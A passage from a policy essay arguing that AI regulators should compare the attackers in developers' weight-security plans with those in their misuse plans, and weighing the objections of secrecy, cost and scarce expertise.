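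There seems to be no published proposal for regulators to compare the attackers in a developer's security plans with those in its misuse plans. The closest is Anthropic's recommendation that developers make a single argument covering both use of their products and theft of their weights. Martino Lena's public taxonomy of safety choices could also include the comparison. A good time to make the comparison is when a company reports an incident, because by then it knows roughly who attacked and how.

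### Secrecy, cost and expertise

Developers can reasonably object that a regulator's files would become a target. A list of which attackers could steal each company's models would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, and hackers reportedly compromised the European Commission in October. This is a strong argument against collecting detailed descriptions of defences in one place, but a weaker one against the comparison, because officials mostly need attacker classes and the reasons for any mismatch. They could read the supporting detail on the developer's premises. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to do this.

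Reporting an unfixed flaw is riskier, because a leak could help others exploit it before the developer has a fix. Under the Code, developers report the main facts first and the root causes later, which handles this risk fairly well.

Cost is a serious objection to stronger security but a minor one to reporting. OpenAI said that tighter controls on training and testing had required "substantial engineering work," considerable computing power, and "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Smaller competitors may be less able to afford such controls, and one expert suggested that OpenAI's request for stricter rules could help it keep its lead. Reporting stolen weights to an office within five days costs almost nothing by comparison, and the company will be investigating the theft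 anyway.

The costs become linked if the comparison reveals a gap that the regulator expects the company to close. A small developer could have to choose between security it can't afford and admitting that its safeguards stop fewer people than it had claimed. The admission would cost little, and customers would at least have an accurate description of the safeguards.

Finding officials with the right expertise may be the hardest part of enforcement. An official who compares the two plans has to know whether a group that can make a pathogen could also hire good hackers, and few people understand both subjects. Companies recruit from the same small pool and pay more than governments. Since the Carnegie study, one of its writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. New York can charge developers for the cost of its office,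 which should help it hire. California could borrow expertise from federal agencies or the AI Office, but SB 53 lets it pass incident reports only to the federal government and other state bodies, and doesn't mention foreign regulators.
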